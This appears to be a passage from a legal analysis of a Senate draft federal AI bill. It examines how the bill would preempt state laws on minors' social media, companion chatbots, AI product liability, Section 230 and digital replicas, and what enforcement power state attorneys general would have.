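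Lecher reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, urged Newsom to veto California's AB 1709. It argued that the bill defined "addictive features" so broadly that it would effectively ban under-16s from social media and cut them off from "essential information and experiences". Because the draft does not define "greater protection", a company could repeat this argument in a preemption case to claim that the California law doesn't protect minors. A court would probably defer to the legislature's view of what is good for teenagers. Even if it didn't, the company would still have to show a conflict under the first sentence of section 441.

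Section 413 would require platforms to tell users when parental tools are active and which controls apply. Suppose a state required platforms to let parents track a child's screen time and barred the platforms from telling the child. A platform could not follow both laws, so Section 441 would preempt the state's secrecy rule. The state could still require platforms to offer the tracking tool.

The state could reply that secret monitoring gives children greater protection, and point out that the second sentence of section 441 has no exception for conflicts. But reading that sentence literally would leave platforms with two requirements they could not both meet. A court would more likely take it to mean that a state law does not conflict with Title IV merely because it demands more. Blackburn could remove the doubt by stating which sentence prevails.

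It is less clear whether states could still require age checks than whether they could restrict infinite scroll. California's 2024 social media law relies on companies having "reasonably determined" that a user is not a minor. Section 422 provides, under the heading "Protections for privacy", that nothing in the Kids Online Safety provisions requires platforms to collect extra data about age or to verify it. A company could argue that Congress had chosen privacy over age checks and that California was obstructing that choice.

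California would have two good answers. Section 422 limits only what the federal provisions require and does not mention state requirements. Title V would also require age verification for every chatbot user in the country, so it would be hard to argue that Congress wanted to protect platforms from age checks.

### California's chatbot laws under Title V

California's first companion-chatbot law, SB 243, has applied since 1 January 2026. Its text, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), requires operators to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break, and it must take reasonable measures against sexually explicit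 content. People injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their losses or $1,000 per violation.

Title V is stricter than California's law in some ways. It would ban minors from using AI companions and require chatbots to remind users of all ages every 30 minutes that they are not talking to a human. But California's law, unlike Title V, requires a suicide protocol and gives injured users a right to sue.

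Whether SB 243 is "at least as protective" as Title V depends on how a court compares them. If it compared the laws as a whole, the federal ban on companions might count heavily against California. If it compared individual provisions, California's suicide protocol would qualify and its three-hour reminder would not. The phrase "any State law or regulation" suggests comparing whole laws. But a state could then lose protection for its strong rules because it also had a weak one, which seems contrary to the clause's purpose.

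Even if SB 243 is weaker than Title V, it would probably stand, because Title V does not expressly preempt weaker laws and the two do not seem to conflict. An operator can easily display the federal notice every half hour and add California's break reminder to every sixth one.

California's second chatbot law, SB 1119, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators named it after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that SB 1119 replaces SB 243's rules for minors with a much longer list, most of which applies from 1 July 2027. Operators must determine every user's age or apply the protections for minors to everyone. Those that admit children must assess the risks before releasing a new chatbot, undergo independent audits, and turn off the chatbot's memory of past conversations by default.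 Lecher adds that the law limits how long minors can use chatbots.

Lecher also reports that operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Eichen and Leong describe a narrower duty. If an operator finds a credible and imminent threat, it must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line.

An operator that excludes minors avoids nearly all of these duties and only has to check ages and publish how it does so. Title V would put every AI companion company in that position by requiring it to exclude minors nationwide. Adam's Law would still be valid, but it would have little left to regulate among apps designed as companions.

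Adam's Law would matter more for general-purpose chatbots. California's definition includes any chatbot that is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", even if nobody designed it for companionship, so Eichen and Leong expect it to cover some general assistants. Title V's ban depends instead on what the chatbot "is designed" to do. A 16-year-old in California might therefore lose access to Replika, a companion app, but keep using a general assistant that had to follow Adam's Law.

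The federal ban would override California's choice to let minors use companion chatbots. In 2025 Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering minors companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or engage in sexual conversations. He promised to work on a bill that would let young people use AI safely, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026). OpenAI supported the law that followed, Adam's Law, praising its "continued access to useful AI tools". Congress could end minors' access to companions without preempting Adam's Law, because the law permits operators to serve minors but doesn't require them to.

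Companies would also have to meet the strictest standard for checking ages. California lets app developers rely on an age signal from the user's operating system, which collects the user's age at account setup. Title V would not accept a birth date that a user merely typed in. For chatbots on the web, California's attorney general has proposed regulations that would allow facial analysis or government identification, among other methods. Colorado's 2026 chatbot law requires companies to estimate the age of users of any publicly available conversational AI service, and Eichen and Leong expect largely the same techniques to satisfy both states. A company could probably use one system everywhere if that system met Title V's requirement that it work "reliably and accurately".

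### What state attorneys general could do

The draft would let state attorneys general enforce parts of federal law on behalf of their residents, in federal or state court. The remedies they could seek depend on which title of the draft they are enforcing. Title I would require developers of all chatbots to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm to users, who include children.

| | Title I: chatbot developers | Title IV: online platforms | Title V: chatbots and companions |
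|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for suing | Violation of the title | Violation of sections 413, 414 or 415 | Violation that harms or threatens residents' interests |
| Remedies | Injunction, damages, restitution, other relief | Injunction, damages, restitution, other relief | Injunction |
| Notice to a federal agency | Federal Trade Commission, before filing if feasible | Federal Trade Commission, before filing if feasible | None required |
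| While a federal case is pending | No new suit under Title I against the same defendant | No new suit under Title IV against the same defendant | No limit stated |

The most important omission is in Title IV, which would let state attorneys general sue over missing safeguards, notices or reports, but not over breaches of the duty of care in section 412. Only the Federal Trade Commission could enforce that duty. If a platform's recommendations pushed a girl toward content about extreme dieting, but the platform had provided all the required settings and notices, her state's attorney general would have no claim under Title IV.

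Section 419 also prevents attorneys general from bringing that claim indirectly. Many state consumer protection laws allow a state to treat a violation of another law as an unfair business practice. Under the draft, a violation of section 412 "shall not form the basis of liability" in an attorney general's case under state law. A state could still enact its own duty of care and sue over violations of it, because liability would rest on the state's standard. If the state copied that duty from section 412, a platform would surely argue that the state was still suing over a violation of section 412. The wording favors the state, since it refers only to violations of section 412 itself.

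In a Title IV case, an attorney general would have to send the Commission written notice and a copy of the complaint before suing, or when filing if earlier notice was not feasible. The Commission could then join the case, move it to federal court and appeal the outcome. If the Commission sued first, no state could start a Title IV case against the same defendant until the federal one ended. Read literally, this restriction would apply even if the state wanted to sue over a different violation. It would not stop a case the state had already filed.

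Title V requires no notice or waiting period, but it gives states a weaker remedy. A state could get a court order requiring a company to keep minors off its AI companions. It could not recover money for children the company had already admitted, while the US Attorney General could seek restitution and penalties of up to $100,000 per violation.

Title I seems to contain a drafting mistake. Its duty of care applies to chatbot developers, but the title lets attorneys general sue a "covered platform", a term the draft defines only for the Kids Online Safety provisions. A developer could argue that it is not a covered platform, so only the Commission can enforce the duty against it.

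Apart from the rule about section 412, none of these limits would apply when a state enforces its own child-safety law. The waiting period covers only suits under the federal titles, so California could sue a chatbot company under Adam's Law without telling the Commission, even during a federal case against the same company. Adam's Law provides for civil actions by public prosecutors and by children who suffer actual harm, according to the official summary on CalMatters' legislation tracker (CalMatters, 2026). A June version proposed penalties of up to $5,000 per child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one, according to the Assembly committee, but legislators amended the bill again before passing it.

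An attorney general would often do better to sue under state law, which would let the state recover money where Title V allows only an injunction, and would leave the state in control of its case. The federal titles would help most in states that have not passed their own laws.

### The First Amendment

A state law that survives preemption can still violate the First Amendment, which limits the power of both Congress and the states to restrict speech. Section 441 could not protect such a law from a First Amendment challenge, because Congress cannot authorize a state to violate the Constitution.

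In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), it upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check visitors' ages. States have long had the power to keep minors from sexual material that is obscene for them, and the Court held that the age check burdened adults' rights only incidentally. Most of what teenagers read on social media is not obscene for minors.

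AB 1709 is therefore more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than to preemption. California could defend it as a rule about product design, since it targets autoplay and infinite scroll regardless of content. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's claim that AB 1709 amounts to a ban on social media would matter much more in a First Amendment case than in a dispute over section 441.

Chatbot laws also raise the question of whether a chatbot's output is protected speech, which the Supreme Court has not settled. Rules on what a chatbot may tell a child would be more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than a requirement to audit it or to check ages. The federal rules would face similar challenges. The Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* includes First Amendment challenges among the legal issues for the House's own child-safety bill.

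### The House version of the Kids Online Safety Act

Early House versions of the Kids Online Safety Act would have preempted much more state law than section 441 would. According to The Washington Times (2025), witnesses at a December 2025 hearing disagreed over House language that would have blocked any state law that "relates to" the federal rules. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, argued that preemption would give all children the same protection. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, answered that states were "light-years ahead" in regulating chatbots. She and another witness, Joel Thayer, suggested blocking only state laws that conflicted with the federal ones.

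The difference could determine whether AB 1709 is preempted. If section 441 preempted every state law that "relates to" Title IV, it would almost certainly override a California rule on infinite scroll for minors, even though a platform could obey both laws.

House leaders then folded the bill into a larger package, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act. In March 2026 the trial lawyers' association AAJ (2026) objected to its "overlapping preemption clauses" and warned of a conflict with state laws that hold platforms responsible when they should reasonably have known that a child was using them. According to an article on Mondaq, 44 state attorneys general urged Congress to adopt the Senate's version instead, arguing that the House bill undermined their enforcement powers.

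The objections led to a revised text, which the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, Brett Guthrie, and its senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, released on 22 June. The law firm Pillsbury describes it as preempting state laws that conflict with it while preserving those that give greater protection, much as section 441 does. The House passed the bill a week later by 267 votes to 117, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the scope of the KIDS Act*. The Center for Democracy and Technology called the new preemption clause "appropriately narrow", according to Crowell & Moring's *House Advances Bipartisan Kids' Online Safety Bill, But Senate Showdown Looms*. Pillsbury warned companies not to expect the bill to create a single national standard.

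The main remaining difference between the House bill and Blackburn's draft is the duty of care, which the House bill lacks. Blackburn has insisted that any legislation include one, according to Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026). If she dropped that demand, families would lose a federal protection that the Commission could enforce. State attorneys general would lose much less, because her draft does not let them enforce that duty, and a state could still enact its own duty of care under either text.

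## Would state lawsuits over harm caused by AI survive?

People who say a chatbot harmed them already sue its developer under state law, and they could keep doing so under Blackburn's draft. Title VII would add a federal claim and override state law only where the two conflict. Title III would repeal Section 230, which blocks some state claims, two years after enactment. State liability statutes written for AI would be more likely to be overridden than ordinary tort law, the mostly judge-made law that lets injured people claim compensation.

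Those suing over harm caused by AI include the families of Adam Raine and Zane Shamblin, who both died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that such plaintiffs rely on familiar doctrines, including negligence, strict product liability and wrongful death. Negligence requires proof that the company was careless, but under strict liability a company may have to pay for harm from a defective product even if it was careful.

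### The federal claim in Title VII

Title VII contains the AI LEAD Act, a bill from Durbin and Hawley that went to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 29 September 2025, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. Individuals, alone or in a class action, could sue an AI developer in federal court, as could state attorneys general and the US Attorney General. They would have to prove that one of these failings caused the harm:

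- The developer did not take reasonable care in designing the system.
- The developer did not take reasonable care to give adequate instructions or warnings.
- The system did not live up to a specific promise the developer had made about it.
- The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when the developer released it, however careful the developer had been.

A plaintiff claiming careless design would usually also have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. A court would waive this requirement if the design was "manifestly unreasonable". Developers would not have to warn users about obvious risks, but a court would presume that a risk was not obvious to anyone under 18.

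The draft's definition of harm covers death, injury, property damage, financial loss, damage to reputation and emotional distress. State product liability law usually does not compensate people for purely financial loss, so the federal claim would sometimes cover more. But companies apparently could not bring that claim, because section 731 gives the right to sue only to individuals and attorneys general, even though the heading of section 711 refers to "harm to business or consumer". A shop that lost money because an AI system mispriced its stock would still need a state claim.

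Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026) describes these liability rules as a "fundamental shift". They would be new in federal law, but state courts have applied similar tests to cars and medicines for decades. The bigger change may be that Title VII defines every AI system as a "product". Courts applying state law have disagreed about whether software is a product, and a family suing under Title VII would not have to prove that it is.

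A company that merely deploys an AI system would usually not be liable for the developer's mistakes. But Section 712 would treat it as the developer if it caused the harm by intentionally misusing the system, or if it deliberately changed the system's purpose or design in a way the developer had neither authorized nor reasonably anticipated.

Suppose a clinic licensed a chatbot to book appointments. If the clinic retrained it without the developer's permission to recommend drug doses, the clinic could be liable as a developer. If the clinic used the chatbot as intended, an injured patient would normally have to sue the developer. The clinic might still have to pay if the developer was insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction, but it could seek reimbursement from the developer.

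State law can be harsher, since many states hold everyone who sells a defective product strictly liable. Section 712 protects a company that licenses an AI system only from liability "for a violation of section 711", so it would not block a state strict liability claim.

### What section 734 would displace

Under section 734, Title VII supersedes state law "only where State law conflicts" with it. A state rule does not conflict merely because it makes a case easier to win. In California, for example, a jury can sometimes find a product defective because it was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, without proof that a better design existed. A developer might argue, as Honda did in *Geier*, that California's test would upset a balance Congress had chosen.

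Title VII's definitions make that argument difficult. Section 711 sets the tests for a "liability action", and section 702 defines that term as a suit under section 731. The requirement to show an alternative design therefore applies only to the federal claim, and state courts can use their own tests. Section 721 also bars developers from using contract terms to waive people's rights under "applicable State law", which would make little sense if Title VII had abolished state claims.

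States could also keep rules that are less generous to plaintiffs, as long as they applied them only to state claims. For example, California generally gives people two years to sue over an injury, while Title VII would give them four years from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. Someone who missed California's deadline would lose the state claim but might still have the federal one. A state could also shield AI developers from its own tort law, but people could still sue them under Title VII.

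Section 721 could conflict with section 1701. Under section 721, courts could not enforce terms of service that bar lawsuits against chatbot companies, so section 734 would displace a state statute requiring them to. But a company could rely instead on the state's ordinary contract law, which is common law and therefore falls within section 1701. Read literally, section 1701 would preserve the waivers that section 721 bans. A court would probably reject that reading, because companies normally enforce such terms under state contract law and section 721 would otherwise achieve very little.

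Section 1701 is much more straightforward for injured people. It protects common law, so negligence and most product liability claims should survive even if a court found that they conflicted with Title VII. It should also protect state wrongful death statutes, because they apply whatever product or conduct caused the death.

A state statute that made AI developers liable without proof of any defect would be less protected from preemption. The Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, the original version of Title VII, would have let states adopt "stronger" protections that aligned with its principles of harm prevention, accountability and transparency. Blackburn kept the original bill's sentence on conflicts with state law but dropped the one allowing stronger protections. Barnes & Thornburg mention only Titles IV and V as expressly allowing greater state protection. A developer could argue that Blackburn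 removed the permission from Title VII deliberately.

Blackburn also dropped the original bill's findings, in which Durbin and Hawley criticized "unpredictable allocations of liability" and said a federal framework would remove barriers to interstate commerce. Those findings would have helped a developer argue that Congress wanted uniform rules. Without them, a strict state statute would probably survive, because a developer can comply with both the state and federal laws and Title VII gives no reason why states should not go further. She could remove most of the doubt by restoring the missing sentence.

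The original bill would have covered any suit filed after enactment, even over earlier harm, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*. Blackburn's Title VII also omits this rule, and courts generally presume that a new statute does not create liability for past conduct. The Raine and Shamblin families would therefore probably have to keep relying on state law.

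### What state attorneys general would gain

Title VII would give state attorneys general a new power to seek injunctions and recover damages for individuals without notifying a federal agency or waiting for a federal case to end. Only the US Attorney General could seek civil penalties. A state limited to an injunction under Title V might also use Title VII to recover money for injured children.

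Title I's duty of care for chatbot developers would give individuals no right to sue, but it could help people who sue under state law. Many states treat the violation of a safety statute as proof, or at least evidence, of negligence, so an injured user could cite a breach of the federal duty.

A state attorney general could similarly argue that the breach was an unfair practice under the state's consumer protection law. Title I does not bar that argument, as Title IV does for its own duty of care. Because the state would be enforcing its own law, it would also avoid an apparent drafting mistake in Title I that lets states sue only a "covered platform".

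Title XIV, which covers labels showing where digital content came from, would let any official authorized by the state sue for an injunction or damages. The notice and waiting rules would be much like those in Title IV. The court would subtract from the state's award any damages that content owners had won in their own suits.

Title XIV leaves state officials free to bring state-law cases in state court, so California could enforce its AI Transparency Act against a company while the Federal Trade Commission was suing it under the federal rules. Section 1407 also leaves copyright owners' rights under other laws unchanged, which should include the right to sue under state contract law when someone breaks a license.

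### What the repeal of Section 230 would change

Since 1996, Section 230's shield for online platforms has limited both state courts and legislatures. AOL, for example, escaped liability for defamatory posts in 1997 (Fortune, 2025).

Repealing Section 230 would not create any new state claims. A person suing a platform over a defamatory post would still have to prove defamation under state law, but the platform could no longer end the case by relying on Section 230. State legislatures would also gain power. Today, Section 230 would probably block a state law that made platforms pay damages for failing to remove AI-generated scam videos posted by users. After the repeal, a platform would need another defense, such as the First Amendment.

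The repeal could also make it easier for users to bring state contract claims over deleted posts. Section 230 protects platforms' good-faith efforts to moderate objectionable material, as Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) explains. Users would still have to show that the platform had broken its terms.

Chatbot developers have less to lose, because Section 230 may not protect them now. It covers content that someone else provides, but a chatbot generates its own answers. Crowell & Moring describes the law on generative AI as unsettled. A federal court in California held in 2024 that X did not lose its protection by using AI to moderate posts. The same court has found that Meta's use of AI to enhance or revise advertisements might fall outside Section 230. A chatbot that gives a user medical advice is even further from hosting other people's posts.

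OpenAI did not rely on Section 230 in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case that a radio host brought after ChatGPT falsely linked him to an embezzlement scheme. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* suggests this was because a court asked to apply Section 230 might have ruled that AI output was not speech at all, and OpenAI could then have lost its First Amendment protection too.

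In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, holding that ChatGPT's disclaimers meant no reasonable person would have taken its output as fact, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The court also found that OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors showed it had not been negligent. Repealing Section 230 would leave both defenses in place.

In December 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn's office proposed a much narrower change. Its outline, *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, would have denied immunity to platforms that purposefully facilitated or solicited content that violated federal criminal law. The March draft would return far more power to the states. Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* (2026) predicts that the repeal, combined with Title VII's right to sue and limits on waivers, will lead to significant litigation.

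### Example: a negligence suit over medical advice

A Florida pastor has sued OpenAI in California state court over medical advice from ChatGPT. He alleges that the advice was dangerous and inaccurate and led him to delay care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. If another user suffered the same injury and sued the developer for negligence in California, she would have to prove that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused her injury.

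| | Today | From 180 days after enactment | From two years after enactment |
|---|---|---|---|
| State negligence claim | Available | Available | Available |
| Federal claim under Title VII | None | Available, probably only for later conduct | Available, probably only for later conduct |
| Contract terms that waive liability | State law decides | Section 721 bans them | Section 721 bans them |
| Section 230 defense | Doubtful | Doubtful | None |
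| First Amendment defense | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled |

Her negligence claim would survive section 734 because the developer could obey both state and federal law by taking reasonable care. Even if a court found a conflict, section 1701 should protect the claim because it arises under common law.

The draft would change the evidence, however. Title V would require the chatbot to tell her, at the start of each conversation and regularly after that, that it does not provide medical services and that she should consult a professional. She could cite a missing notice as evidence of negligence. A developer that included the notice could rely on it much as OpenAI relied on its disclaimers in *Walters*, but she could answer that a standard notice was inadequate if the chatbot then told her she did not need a doctor.

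The developer would probably fail if it also argued that California could not demand a stronger warning than Title V does, just as states cannot require their own health warnings on cigarette packs. Section 505(e) preserves state laws that are at least as protective of chatbot users.

She could add a federal claim under Title VII, which would spare her a dispute over whether a chatbot is a product. But adding that claim would also let the developer move the case to federal court. If she preferred a state court, she might sue under state law alone.

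Her main difficulties would remain if the draft became law. She would still have to prove that the advice caused her to delay treatment, and the developer might dispute that it owed her any duty. OpenAI has similarly argued, in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a victim's widow is also contesting the company's First Amendment defense. Repealing Section 230 would not remove either defense.

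## Which state laws on digital replicas would fall?

Blackburn's draft would override almost none of the digital replica laws that states already have. Title XII contains the bill's strongest preemption language, but it would mainly block claims that states create after the bill becomes law, and only when the replica appears in an "expressive work" such as a song or film.

### The federal right

Title XII is the NO FAKES Act. Currently, people whose voice or face has been copied rely mostly on the right of publicity, state law that lets people control how others use their identity. Every state recognizes some version of it, according to the law blog Byte Back (2026), but the scope varies considerably. Eight states have also passed laws specifically on AI-generated replicas.

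The draft would give everyone, famous or not, a federal right to authorize digital replicas of their voice or appearance. A replica must be computer-generated, "highly realistic" and "readily identifiable" as a particular person, so the right would not cover a human impressionist or a crude cartoon. People could not sell the right during their lifetime but could license it for up to ten years at a time. After death, it would pass to their heirs for ten years. The heirs could renew it in five-year periods, up to 70 years after the death, but only if they kept using the person's voice or likeness in public.

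A person could sue anyone who knowingly published an unauthorized replica, or who knowingly distributed a tool designed mainly to copy specific people. Minimum damages would be $5,000 per work against an individual and $25,000 against most companies. A website that made no good-faith effort to follow the takedown rules could owe up to $750,000 per work. The right would not cover news, commentary, parody or most documentaries, unless the replica was sexually explicit.

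Title XII would also count as an intellectual property law under Section 230, which does not shield platforms from such laws. People could therefore enforce the federal right against platforms without waiting for Title III to repeal Section 230. Today, Section 230 may block state replica claims, because federal appeals courts disagree about whether its intellectual property exception covers state law.

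### What the preemption clause removes

Section 1202(g)(1) would preempt "any cause of action under State law" that protects a person's voice and likeness rights in connection with a digital replica "in an expressive work". It would preempt a state claim even if the claim were identical to the federal right.

The clause refers to a "cause of action", which is a right to sue, so it does not expressly stop a state from prosecuting someone, requiring a label or regulating performers' contracts. The draft does not define "expressive work". Songs, films and video games clearly qualify. A toothpaste advertisement with a fake celebrity endorsement probably does not, because courts in right-of-publicity cases usually treat advertising separately from expressive works.

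Summaries of the NO FAKES Act, which Blackburn and her co-sponsors also introduced as a standalone bill, often leave out this limit. Senator Blackburn's office lists "preempting future state laws regulating digital replicas" among the bill's features in *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*. Donaldson (2026) describes it in much the same way in *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*. But the standalone bill's preemption clause, like the draft's, mentions only expressive works, so a state could probably still create a new claim over fake endorsements.

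Section 1202(g)(2) then preserves three groups of state claims:

- claims "regarding a digital replica" under statutes or common law that existed on the day before enactment
- claims under statutes "specifically regulating" sexually explicit or election-related replicas, whenever the state passed them
- claims over products or services "capable of producing" replicas, under statutes or common law that existed on the day before enactment

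Because "nothing in this section" may preempt these claims, a company could not use Title XII to argue that they fall by implication either.

### Two different cut-off dates

The standalone bill, the U.S. Senate's *Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe Act of 2025* (2025), set the cut-off for older state laws at 2 January 2025. Blackburn's March draft changed it to the day before enactment, so Byte Back and Donaldson are both wrong to give the January date for that draft. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved a new standalone version on 18 June 2026, and the text that the U.S. Congress published six days later uses the January date again.

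The sponsors probably chose 2 January 2025 to protect laws that took effect the day before. The University of Akron's *NO FAKES Act* mentions new laws in California, New York and Illinois starting on 1 January, and predicts that the bill will spare them.

The difference matters for states that acted later, such as Arkansas, which extended its 2016 publicity statute to AI-generated likenesses in 2025. Under the March draft, that change would be in time. Under the standalone bill, Arkansas would have to persuade a court that its 2016 statute already covered replicas, or lose the claim for songs and films.

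A cut-off tied to the date of enactment also gives states a reason to hurry. As the bill neared passage, legislators could adopt replica laws before the cut-off, and the more states that did so, the less uniform the result would be. A fixed date in the past avoids this, but it overrides laws that states passed before they could know what Congress would do.

Neither version defines "in existence". If a governor had signed a replica law before the cut-off but it took effect months later, a studio could argue that no claim existed in time. The state would answer that a signed statute exists even before anyone can sue under it. Title XII would take effect 180 days after the draft's enactment. A state law passed the week after enactment would therefore miss the cut-off, but people could presumably sue under it until the federal title took effect.

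### Applying the clause to state laws

| State law | Under the March draft | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act, claims over copied voices | Survives | Existed before enactment |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act, claims over copying tools | Survives | Existed before enactment; tools "capable of producing" replicas |
| California's AB 1836, replicas of dead performers | Survives | Existed before enactment |
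| California's AB 2602, performers' contracts | Very likely survives | Not a "cause of action" |
| New York's 2024 law on replica contracts | Very likely survives | Not a "cause of action" |
| New York's S.8420-A, synthetic performers in advertisements | Survives | Not "readily identifiable" as a real person |
| Minnesota's election-deepfake law | Survives | "Election-related digital replica" |
| A copy of AB 1836 passed after enactment | Falls | "Any cause of action" over an "expressive work" |
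| A law on fake nude images passed after enactment | Uncertain | "Sexually explicit conduct" |

Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 protects people's voices and lets them sue distributors of software whose main purpose is to produce a particular person's voice or likeness without consent. Donaldson concludes that the act would survive the standalone bill, and the same would be true under the March draft.

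Tennessee might find it harder to strengthen the ELVIS Act later. Rothman (2025), a law professor, points out in *Revised No FAKES Act Still Poses Danger of Our Losing Control* that the standalone bill does not explain what happens when a state amends an old statute after the cut-off. If Tennessee doubled the damages for cloning a singer's voice two years after the draft's enactment, the most natural answer is that the original claim would survive and the increase would not. If so, the draft would preserve the ELVIS Act roughly as it stood on the day before enactment.

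California's governor signed two digital replica bills in September 2024. One of them, AB 1836, requires anyone using AI to replicate a dead performer to first get consent from whoever owns the performer's rights, according to *Boom in State Digital Replica Legislation Fuels Need for Federal Publicity Right* (2024), from the technology policy think tank ITIF. The law applies to films and sound recordings, so section 1202(g)(1) would remove claims under it if there were no exception for older laws.

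AB 2602 applies to living performers. It makes a contract term that allows a replica to replace a performer's work unenforceable if the term lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and the performer was represented by neither a lawyer nor a union. The preemption clause does not cover this law because the law regulates contracts and does not create a right to sue. For the same reason, the law may not qualify for the exception for existing "causes of action", and a studio could still argue that it conflicts with Title XII's own rules on licenses.

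The studio would probably lose. Under Title XII, a license is valid "only if" it is in writing, is signed and describes the intended uses reasonably specifically. Those are minimum conditions, and nothing in the title makes every license that meets them enforceable. In practice the two laws hardly differ, because a contract too vague under California's law would usually be too vague under the federal rule.

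New York's relevant laws include a 2020 statute on deceased performers and a 2024 law on contracts for digital replicas. ITIF describes the 2024 law as covering only deceased performers, apparently confusing it with the 2020 statute. *Striking the Right Balance*, a Vermont Law School article, describes New York's replica law as emphasizing informed consent and voiding exploitative contracts. The 2020 statute would survive because of its date, and the 2024 law would survive for much the same reasons as AB 2602.

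In December 2025 New York also passed S.8420-A, which requires advertisers to disclose when they use a "synthetic performer". The law would survive under either version of the bill because the same character could not be both a synthetic performer and a digital replica. New York defines a synthetic performer as one that is not recognizable as any real performer, whereas a digital replica must be readily identifiable as a real individual. Byte Back considers it a closer question, partly because New York passed the law after the standalone bill's cut-off, but the date should not matter if the definitions do not overlap.

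### Election and sexual deepfakes

Minnesota's 2023 law makes it a crime to spread certain deepfakes in the period before an election to influence the result. It also lets the person depicted, an injured candidate or the state attorney general ask a court for an injunction. The draft would leave the criminal penalty standing because it is not a "cause of action", and the injunction claims because they fall under the exception for statutes on election-related replicas. That exception has no cut-off date, so Minnesota could strengthen its law later and other states could copy it.

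The greater danger to Minnesota's law is a 2025 challenge by the social media company X under the First Amendment and Section 230. Title III would eventually remove the Section 230 argument, but not the First Amendment one.

The exception for sexual replicas has no cut-off date either, but it leaves out some intimate images. The draft borrows its definition of "sexually explicit conduct" from a federal criminal statute, which covers sexual acts and the lascivious display of the genitals, anus or pubic area, so a fake topless photograph of a classmate would often fall outside it. If a state banned such images after the draft's enactment, the exception would not cover all of them. For those it does not cover, the state would have to argue that the picture is not an "expressive work", or that the law protects the classmate's privacy rather than her "visual likeness rights". Those are decent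 arguments, but it seems unlikely that Blackburn meant victims to depend on them.

Rothman asks a related question about statutes that ban sharing intimate images, whether real or fake. A court might find that such a statute does not "specifically" regulate replicas. If the statute predates the cut-off, the state could use the exception for existing laws instead, but only if a court accepted the statute as a law "regarding a digital replica".

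### Older laws that never mention replicas

The words "regarding a digital replica" may exclude many decades-old publicity and privacy laws that apply to any unauthorized use of a person's identity. Rothman notes that these laws can cover AI replicas even though they weren't written for that purpose. If "regarding" covered only laws that single out replicas, Title XII would preserve an ELVIS Act claim over a cloned song but remove an ordinary publicity claim over the same song.

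That would be a strange result, and a court could avoid it by asking whether the claim concerns a replica, whatever the statute calls it. The March draft also has a safeguard, section 1701, that the standalone bill lacks. Old publicity law should count as "generally applicable" on either reading of that clause, because it applies to photographs and impersonators as much as to AI. Section 1701 could also resolve Rothman's question about a state court that first recognizes a common-law publicity right after the cut-off.

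### Identical laws, different results

Suppose the draft became law, and a month later Oregon passed an exact copy of California's AB 1836. One actor then dies in California and another in Oregon. Neither family licenses a replica, because neither wants one made. Fifteen years later, a studio uses replicas of both actors in a new film without asking the families.

The federal right would have lapsed after ten years because neither family had used the actor's likeness in public. California protects dead performers for 70 years, so the Californian family could still sue under state law. The Oregon family could not, even though its state had passed the same statute, because that statute was not in force on the day before the federal act was enacted. The preemption clause covers "any" state claim of this type and has no time limit, though the family might argue that an expired federal right cannot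 preempt anything.

Rothman argues that this unequal treatment of states could be unconstitutional, since it gives more authority to states such as California and Tennessee that legislated quickly. Courts have not been very receptive to that argument. A 1992 federal law let Nevada keep its existing sports betting while barring most other states from authorizing their own. New Jersey objected to the unequal treatment, and a federal appeals court rejected the objection in 2013. The Supreme Court struck the law down in 2018, but it did so because Congress may not dictate what state legislatures enact. A preemption clause that gives people a federal right and displaces state claims does not do that. The unfairness to Oregon is therefore more a reason for Congress to rewrite the clause than for a court to strike it down.

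### Would a uniform right be better?

Supporters want a national right because songs, films and advertisements circulate nationally. For example, an AI-altered advertisement showing customers or employees may be lawful in one state and expose the company to liability in another, according to Byte Back. ITIF's *The NO FAKES Act Needs Changes to Protect Video Games* (2026) calls a federal approach "urgently needed" and says some state laws are vague or undermine free speech. The standalone bill's backers include Hollywood, the recording industry and large technology firms, according to S&P Global.

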